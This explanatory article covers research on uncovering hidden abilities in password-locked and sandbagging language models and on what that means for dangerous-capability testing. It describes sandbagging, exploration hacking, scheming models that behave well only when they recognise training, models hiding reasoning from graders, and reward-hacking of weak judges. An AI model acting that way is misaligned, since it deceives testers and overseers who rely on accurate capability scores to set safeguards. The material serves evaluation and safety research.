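A single good demonstration can unlock many password-locked models, but for some tasks nobody can write one, because the hidden ability may exceed that of every available person and model. Grading an answer is often easier than writing one. For example, people can test a program that none of them could have written. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried to unlock their models with reinforcement learning, giving each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not.

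### Training a model on its own best answers

One of their methods was expert iteration. Starting from the locked model, and without using the password, they repeated three steps 50 times:

1. The model writes one answer to each of 640 problems.
2. A program grades the answers and keeps the best 64, choosing at random between equally good ones.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on those 64 answers produces the model for the next round.

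The model in effect writes its own demonstrations, and the grader picks which ones to use. If the locked model solves 2% of the problems, about 13 of its 640 answers are correct. All 13 go into the training set, and 51 wrong answers fill the remaining places. About 20% of the training answers are then correct, ten times the model's own rate, so training on them should raise its success rate. Once the model solves more than 10% of the problems, every answer in the training set is correct.

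The other main method was iterated preference training, which uses an algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO). In each of 12 rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of about 1,100 problems, and the researchers kept the pairs with different scores. Training then made the better answer y⁺ more probable relative to the worse answer y⁻ by lowering this error:

error = −log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

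Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability at the start of the round, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, which was 0.1, controls how far the model must move from its starting point to reduce the error. At the start of a round, p equals p₀ and the error is about 0.69. If training makes the better answer ten times as probable and the worse one a tenth as probable, the error falls to about 0.49. The next round uses new answers from the improved model.

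A pair is useful only if one answer is right and the other wrong. If the model solves each problem with probability s, this happens with probability 2s(1 − s). A round yields about 43 useful pairs at a success rate of 2%, but only about two at 0.1%.

Neither method needs demonstrations, but both need many graded answers. The full runs used 32,000 for expert iteration and 26,400 for iterated DPO.

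### How much performance came back

Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and criticising code. They did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, which is very bad at these problems. The model still had the ability, since a single demonstration had recovered most of it.

The contrast between demonstrations and reinforcement learning was sharpest in models trained to produce nonsense without the password, drawing every token from the same fixed random distribution whatever the question. Demonstrations unlocked these models almost as efficiently as the others, but reinforcement learning failed. The one exception was a model that scored above chance after the first round of DPO. Greenblatt and colleagues call this exception very surprising and suspect it is related to how training on a few weak answers can disrupt the password lock.

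The result on code is better evidence than the one on critiques. The program graded each critique by comparing it with GPT-4's explanation of the mistake, so a tester who could grade critiques this way would already have demonstrations to train on. Also, with the password, the locked model imitated a strong critic that had itself learned from iterated DPO with a closely related reward. Some of the apparent recovery on critiques may therefore come from the reward teaching the skill again rather than uncovering a hidden one.

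Even the code result may overstate how well training recovers abilities hidden in other ways. The weak model had learned from the strong model's answers, so even when it failed, it was attempting a good solution, and it sometimes succeeded. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model with a more naturally hidden ability might never show it during training.

### Why a reward needs a success

Many reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to the same problem. Leaving out a scaling factor, the push that training gives to answer i is

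pushᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer and r̄ is the average reward for the group. If one of 16 answers is correct, the average is 0.0625. Training pushes the correct answer up by about 0.94 and each wrong one down by about 0.06. If all 16 are wrong, every push is zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is true of several common methods, so a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to its training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task far beyond the model's reach, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

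The methods used on the locked models fail for the same reason. With no correct answers, DPO has no pairs to learn from, and expert iteration trains on 64 failures chosen at random.

A low success rate can be almost as bad as none. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 15% if the model succeeds once in a hundred tries and 1.6% if it succeeds once in a thousand. More attempts raise this chance, but they don't help if the model never succeeds.

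More sophisticated rewards may not help either. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a map of ten branches, each ten points long, meeting at a central point, and asked it for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The model never found the right path, whether trained with plain reinforcement learning or with any of three methods that reward useful intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. Two of these methods counted a step as useful if attempts that continued from it succeeded more often. None of the model's own attempts succeeded, so no step counted as useful. When stronger models made the continuations instead, many steps did earn a reward, but the model still didn't learn the task and often ended up repeating itself.

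Mixing in easier maps with five branches of five points, which the model could sometimes solve, worked. After enough practice on these, the model began to solve the hard maps too. But the easier maps had to exercise the right skill. When they had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop, and when the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

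A tester could use the same approach on a hidden ability, starting with related problems that the model sometimes solves. But this kind of training can also teach the model something new. A model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on the five-branch maps solved about 65% of the hard ones, which the original model had never solved. If this happened in a test for a hidden ability, the tester could not conclude from the final score that the model had the ability before training.

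### Prompting and steering compared with training

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ways of recovering hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, both prompting and fine-tuning recovered the abilities of password-locked models. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the hardest models to unlock, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it as the most dependable method.

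Whether prompting can recover a hidden capability probably depends on how the model was trained to hide it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their multiple-choice model to answer weakly even when the prompt contained a correctly answered question, and Taylor and colleagues found prompting unreliable. Training on the wrong kind of data can also fail. Taylor and colleagues taught models not to refuse requests, but this did not remove the hidden underperformance, probably because giving a poor answer is not a refusal.

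Le and colleagues later showed that steering can work if it sets the hidden state's position along a direction, as Tan and colleagues' correction does, instead of adding a fixed amount. In one small model, the locked position was −28, the unlocked position was 68, and accuracy rose steeply at around 31. Adding 40 to the locked position would move it only to 12, well below 31, and might have no visible effect.

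On eleven password-locked models, setting the position recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. On three of the password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. On code, it recovered at least 92% in three models built for programming and 39% in a general model, whose performance with the password also suffered.

This method changes no weights and needs no graded answers, so it could help when nobody can write a demonstration, but the tester has to know what the hidden states look like when the model performs well. Le and colleagues could find out by using the password, and two to five pairs of good and bad cases were enough. Without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap in a test on hazardous knowledge. A direction taken from models that underperformed for a different reason, because they were instructed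 to answer wrongly, recovered almost nothing in models with a fine-tuned lock.

Like reinforcement learning, steering can therefore build on a few cases of good performance, but someone has to obtain those cases first.

### When the judge is weak

The rewards so far came from tests or answer keys. For harder tasks, the grader may be a person or model that can't reliably recognise a good answer.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on code by replacing the tests with ratings from 1 to 5 by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training went faster at first, probably because ratings can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Eventually, though, the programs got worse, because the highest-rated answers were not always correct.

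The rating instructions suggest one way this could happen. The judge was supposed to give a 3 to a good solution with a small mistake and a 4 if it was unsure whether the solution was correct. A program the judge couldn't follow would therefore get a higher rating than one with a single visible error. It is unknown whether the model exploited this, but reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that gets a high rating, including confusing the judge.

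Random mistakes do less harm. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary models, with no deliberately hidden capabilities, on answer keys in which they had replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most models learned about as well as with a perfect key. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even when 70% was wrong, while Llama models did worse once half was wrong.

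A plausible reason for this tolerance is that correct answers to different problems often come from the same methods, while the errors in wrong answers tend to differ from problem to problem. Learning a sound method therefore helps with many problems. The Llama models seem to have memorised individual answers instead, since they learned the wrong ones about as easily as the right ones.

Before training, Rahman and colleagues removed every problem that a model failed in all 16 trial attempts, so each model could already solve everything it practised at least occasionally. These results therefore don't show that a weak judge can make up for a lack of successful attempts.

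They also tried replacing the answer key with rewards based on the model's own output. Rewarding confident answers eventually ruined performance in every case. Rewarding the model's most common answer worked only for models with extra training in mathematics. Another model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as it learned to give the same answer every time and so always agree with itself. This method would be especially unsuitable for a password-locked model, because its most common answer is likely to be the weak one.

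Some researchers are more hopeful about doing without outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports matching or exceeding human supervision on various tasks. Its method searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another.

But a set of labels can be consistent and still track the wrong thing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper relative of this method along with several others. Some used no labels at all, and some used labels only from a much easier task, such as judging whether one number is larger than another. The researchers made the tests harder in three ways that they expect to be common in practice:

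- Something other than the truth stood out. When the models had to judge whether public statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.
- Nearly all the training examples were of one kind, such as harmless computer commands with few or no malicious ones.
- Some questions had no definite answer. A good method should be confident about arithmetic and unsure about political values.

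No method was reliable on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly. These models weren't hiding anything, so the methods failed because it is hard to find the truth without labels. The task would probably be even harder with a model that also gives weak answers when it labels its own data.

### Supervised training first, then reinforcement learning

Even weak demonstrations can help recover hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues took locked models that imitated Pythia 1B, fine-tuned them on a few answers from the somewhat better Pythia 7B, and then began reinforcement learning. The models often reached high performance in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone.

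Training on mediocre demonstrations can make a large difference because it raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer to reinforce. Suppose a locked model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and mediocre demonstrations raise that to one in five. The chance that a group of 16 answers contains a correct one then rises from 1.6% to 97%. The model still fails on most attempts, but reinforcement learning now has correct answers to reward.

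Stopping the supervised training before the model's accuracy peaked worked best. Greenblatt and colleagues don't explain why, but longer training may make the model copy the weaker model's way of answering more closely, which leaves less variety for reinforcement learning to select from.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains what each kind of training can be expected to achieve. Supervised training should bring a model at least to this level:

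guaranteed level = min(quality of the demonstrations, quality the model can imitate)

If the demonstrations are mediocre, training on them guarantees only mediocre performance, even though the model may be capable of much more. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by the quality of demonstrations, but it depends on the model producing better answers. A model that underperforms on purpose might avoid giving those answers during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. This would be easiest for a model that knew which answers would earn a high reward, since a model that didn't know might give one by accident.

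According to Redwood Research, supervised training could help here by making better answers more common, and it may also weaken whatever was causing the model to underperform. This second effect might not extend beyond inputs that resemble the demonstrations.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar benefit in an ordinary Llama model with 3 billion weights. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning or with only the final solutions. When reinforcement learning used just eight problems, or rewarded the model's most common answer, only the version trained on full reasoning improved substantially. When 70% of the answer key was wrong, that version also needed extra pretraining on mathematics to do so. Training on so many worked examples probably taught the model new skills, so this is evidence that the order of training matters,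 but not that the ability was hidden.

In April 2026, Ryd and colleagues applied supervised training followed by reinforcement learning to models that underperform, in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. The combination succeeded where each method was unreliable alone. This fits the methods' known weaknesses. A model that imitates a weak supervisor can stop improving at the supervisor's level, while reinforcement learning can stall for lack of good answers or reward answers that merely please the judge. The result depends on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use.

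## What this means for sandbagging and capability tests

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards they need. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, describes stronger protections for GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the company's Critical level of hacking ability. If that ability had stayed hidden during the tests, OpenAI might have released the model with weaker protections.

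Experiments on forgetting and on password-locked models show that brief training can often uncover a hidden ability. How reassuring this is depends on why a model scores low.

### Three causes of a low score

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of an ability on a test. Either the model or the people in charge of it can intend this suppression. The paper builds on work by van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who showed that leading models can do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on others.

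A developer might train a model to do badly on tests in order to avoid restrictions, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. Developers can also weaken a model without intending to deceive testers. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective on some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. It planned to alter prompts, steer the model's hidden states or lightly fine-tune the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, and the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model notes that an earlier version described the original safeguards. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, and they concerned ordinary use rather than safety tests. But an outsider testing the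 public model's skill at AI research could have mistaken their effects for a lack of ability.

The low score is often unintentional. The prompt may be poor, the model may refuse, or the scoring program may reject the format of its answers. Fine-tuning on another task may also have caused spurious forgetting. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow unlearning method that only hides it.

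These accidents matter because other people may later find a better prompt or retrain the model. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes the weights, which it can't take back. In a post about their research on locked models, Roger and Greenblatt argue that the developer must then estimate what people could do with the model several years later, when they have tools that don't exist yet.

### The argument from recovery to sandbagging

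The results on locked models suggest a hopeful argument:

1. When training hides an ability, it hides it only shallowly.
2. A sandbagging model hides its ability in a similar way.
3. Testers have good demonstrations of the task.

If all of this is true, brief training on the demonstrations will reveal the ability. A score that stays low afterwards is then good evidence that the model lacks it.

Ordinary password-locking hides abilities only shallowly. But models locked from the start were harder to unlock, and fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden performance in the most resistant model that Le and colleagues trained. *The Elicitation Game* used a training method called circuit-breaking to make some of its locks harder to remove. How deeply an ability is hidden therefore depends on the training that hid it.

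The argument is much weaker when the developer is the one hiding the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues did not model a developer who works hard to deceive auditors. Such a developer could use "self-destructing" models, which are designed to defeat later fine-tuning. Roger and Greenblatt think that a company covering up a capability could probably also rig the fine-tuning test. Tan and colleagues warn that their account of how locks work could help someone train a model that resists unlocking.

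### Does sandbagging resemble a password lock?

Even two artificial kinds of underperformance can work quite differently. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever was holding performance down. At the best noise level, models instructed to underperform typically scored about twice as high as they did without noise. Password-locked models scored only about 9% higher on average, and they gained about 4% even on tasks where they were already performing well.

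A model told to underperform and a locked model can also give different wrong answers. When researchers told Llama 3 8B to underperform on multiple-choice questions, it chose mainly by position, and options E and F made up 58% of its answers. A locked model that has learned to imitate a weaker model makes that model's more natural mistakes.

A model that underperforms for reasons of its own could differ from both. Greenblatt, Taylor and their colleagues point to several possible differences:

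- A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, such as answering weakly unless the password is present. In other models, hiding may depend on the context in much more complicated ways.
- Good answers remain a prominent alternative for a locked model, because it has practised giving them. A sandbagging model might never have practised them and might have to work them out.
- Locked models don't control what they learn from demonstrations. A sandbagging model might perform well whenever it recognises training and continue to underperform elsewhere.
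- Locked models have learned when to underperform and don't need to reason about it. A sandbagging model may have to, which could give it away to anyone who reads its reasoning.

At least one of these differences might make sandbagging easier to remove. Roger and Greenblatt also note that more capable models usually learn from fewer examples, so future sandbagging models might need even fewer demonstrations than the locked ones.

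They are more worried about how far the effect of training spreads. In their experiments, training on demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the model's abilities in others, but nothing in the model worked against this. They propose a stricter test in which an opposing team retrains the model at intervals during the attempt to unlock it. The team could choose where the model underperformed, as long as each new version still fitted the training data well. If the attempt succeeded, the result would not depend on the model generalising in a convenient way.

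Another approach, described in *Propensities Please* (2026), is to give a model a reason to sandbag without training it to give weak answers. The researchers tell the model that versions which score too well on tests of dangerous capabilities undergo further training and can then no longer help anyone. The model then answers harmless questions, with or without a preceding note that presents them as part of the Research Sabotage Assessment Battery, a made-up test of dangerous capabilities. To reinforce the claim, the researchers also fine-tune the model on invented documents.

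The experiment counts only questions that the same model answered correctly without the note, so a wrong answer can't simply mean that the model never had the ability. It could still be due to chance, because a model that gets a question right 80% of the time will miss it in one out of five repeats even with no reason to sandbag. Asking the same questions a second time without the note would show how many errors to expect by chance.

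### When good demonstrations are missing

The need for good demonstrations is a more practical problem. Roger and Greenblatt distinguish between having too few to cover every dangerous ability and having none. There may be no good demonstrations of a task if no human expert can do it, or if a model does it best through reasoning that people don't understand.

Fine-tuning on another model's demonstrations can also cause problems. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained to reason at length often develop their own style, which this training could disrupt. That disruption might then lower the score. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to produce an ideal answer to train on.

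A tester without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, but only if the tester can grade answers reliably and the model succeeds at least occasionally. Roger and Greenblatt think there is a reasonable chance that their results considerably overstate how well this method would work on a model that is trying to sandbag.

### A moderate update

Roger and Greenblatt call their findings "a moderate update" against the idea that scheming models, which secretly work against their developers, could sandbag effectively on the kinds of task in their study. They now think this is less likely, but they don't rule it out. They suggest that people who had been more pessimistic than they were should change their minds more.

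They expect that 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the gap in a scheming model on a task as narrow as mathematics problems, assuming the model resembles current language models. Their experiments don't test this directly, because none of their models was scheming.

Their co-author Krasheninnikov was slightly more cautious in a talk, calling the result "a slight update". The slides for another presentation of the research by Greenblatt and colleagues call the update "moderate" only for tasks with good demonstrations, and smaller where testers can only judge the model's answers.

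Password-locked models are less informative about accidental failures. According to Roger and Greenblatt, they could overstate how hard it is to elicit an ability, since training an ordinary model to be useful in a few areas often improves it in many others. They could also understate the difficulty, because good answers may be less prominent in a model that nobody trained to give them. Research on forgetting supports this second concern, since recovering a forgotten ability sometimes took far more retraining than removing a password lock.

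Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations also doesn't show what a model could do with better tools, or after a much larger training run that taught it new skills. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that their method may not indicate how much harm a model could do after such improvements.

### One demonstration of the test task

Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried brief training in a more realistic test. For each model and task, they chose a problem the model had struggled with and fine-tuned the model many times on a single correct solution from a stronger model. They kept the version that improved most on the task.

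The table shows some results for the two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak, and two ordinary ones, Baobab and Llama 3.1 8B. Oak was locked only on hacking tasks.

| Model | Locked on the tested task? | Solution used for training | Tested on | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Yes | Hacking | Hacking | 35 |
| Oak | Yes | Reasoning | Hacking | 0 |
| Cedar | Yes | Science questions | Hacking | 17 |
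| Cedar | Yes | Science questions | Tic-tac-toe | 41 |
| Baobab | No | Science questions | Science questions | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Reasoning | Reasoning | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Coding | Reasoning | 10 |

When the demonstration came from the test task, both locked models did better than they had with their passwords. This supports the hopeful argument for tasks with clear right answers, although both were built from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

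Choosing the best version after the fact probably inflates all the gains somewhat. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its score will typically vary by about 5 points from run to run, and the best of five runs will average about 6 points too high. Chance could therefore explain part of a 10-point gain, but it could hardly explain a 35-point gain.

In tic-tac-toe, training could also teach a model the winning moves. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the demonstration. After training on one game, most models won or drew nearly every time, whether or not they had been underperforming. Gains on this task are therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability.

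### Why training on other tasks gave mixed results

Taylor and colleagues write in their introduction that demonstrations are ineffective when they come from tasks on which the models were not underperforming. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that unlocking spreads across subjects, even when each subject has its own password.

The conflict largely disappears because Greenblatt and colleagues took their demonstrations from locked subjects. Training on one of Cedar's many locked tasks also transferred to the others, except when that task was tic-tac-toe. But training on Oak's unlocked tasks did not transfer to its locked one.

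A tester who doesn't know where a model underperforms can't tell in advance which of these cases applies. If the model still scores low on a dangerous task after training on harmless ones, it may lack the ability or may be hiding only that ability. To rule out selective hiding, the tester would need a demonstration of the dangerous task itself, which may be the hardest kind to obtain because it could mean writing out instructions for causing serious harm.

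### Removing underperformance without detecting it

A large gain after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging, because ordinary models sometimes improve too. In a blind contest, testers could not reliably tell locked models from ordinary ones, even after the rules allowed them to train the models.

The difficulty grows when sandbagging is rare. Let p be the share of models that sandbag, and f the share of ordinary models that also improve after training. If every sandbagging model improves, the probability that an improved model was sandbagging is

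p / (p + (1 − p) f)

For example, suppose 5 out of 100 models sandbag, and training improves all 5 of them and a fifth of the other 95. Then 24 models improve, but only 5 of those, or 21%, were sandbagging. The numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any test that flags many ordinary models.

Testers can get a better score without solving this problem by training every model on demonstrations and using the resulting score, whatever caused the improvement. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now, using demonstrations of the test task. If the training taught the model something new, the score will overstate what the model could do before. That error may be acceptable when testers want to know how dangerous the model could become, especially if users will also be able to fine-tune it.

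Detecting sandbagging still matters because a sandbagging model might also be deceptive in other ways, as the AI Security Institute explains in its study summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. Fine-tuning could force such a model to give better answers without changing its aims. Roger and Greenblatt also worry about models that deliberately do poor work when they help with safety research or check other models' output. An accurate score from a fine-tuned copy would not prevent this in the version people use.

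### What developers do in practice

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues reported that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning in their capability tests, and that Anthropic had already done so with Claude 3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes another approach. For many chemical and biological weapons tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Experts worked with this version using extended reasoning, web search and research tools. The description of the test setup does not mention fine-tuning the model on good answers to the test tasks.

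Using a helpful-only model addresses refusal, the most obvious reason for a low score. It does not necessarily address sandbagging, since Taylor and colleagues found that training locked models not to refuse did not restore their performance. Even Anthropic's helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

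Anthropic also looked for sandbagging directly by having a grader model rate 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the automated biology tests and 300 from the hacking tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or for considering it. If the grader could recognise every case, finding none in 500 would make it unlikely that more than about 0.6% of the biology transcripts contained any. But the grader can assess only what the model writes, and Taylor and colleagues' testers found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so a transcript with no signs of sandbagging is weaker evidence that none occurred.

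Outside testers could check the developer's work, but the AI Security Institute notes that such testers don't always have the access they need to train a model. They may then have to rely on the developer to fine-tune it, which would be of little use if the developer were the one hiding the ability.

Hidden ability matters most where a developer concludes that a model falls short of a danger threshold. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so uncovering more of that ability would not change the classification. It concluded that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, partly because the model showed little originality and poor strategic judgment. Good demonstrations of such open-ended abilities are hard to write, so it would be difficult to use brief fine-tuning to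 check whether the model is hiding them. Despite concluding that the model could not replace these experts, Anthropic kept the expanded restrictions on biology research it had introduced for Mythos 5.
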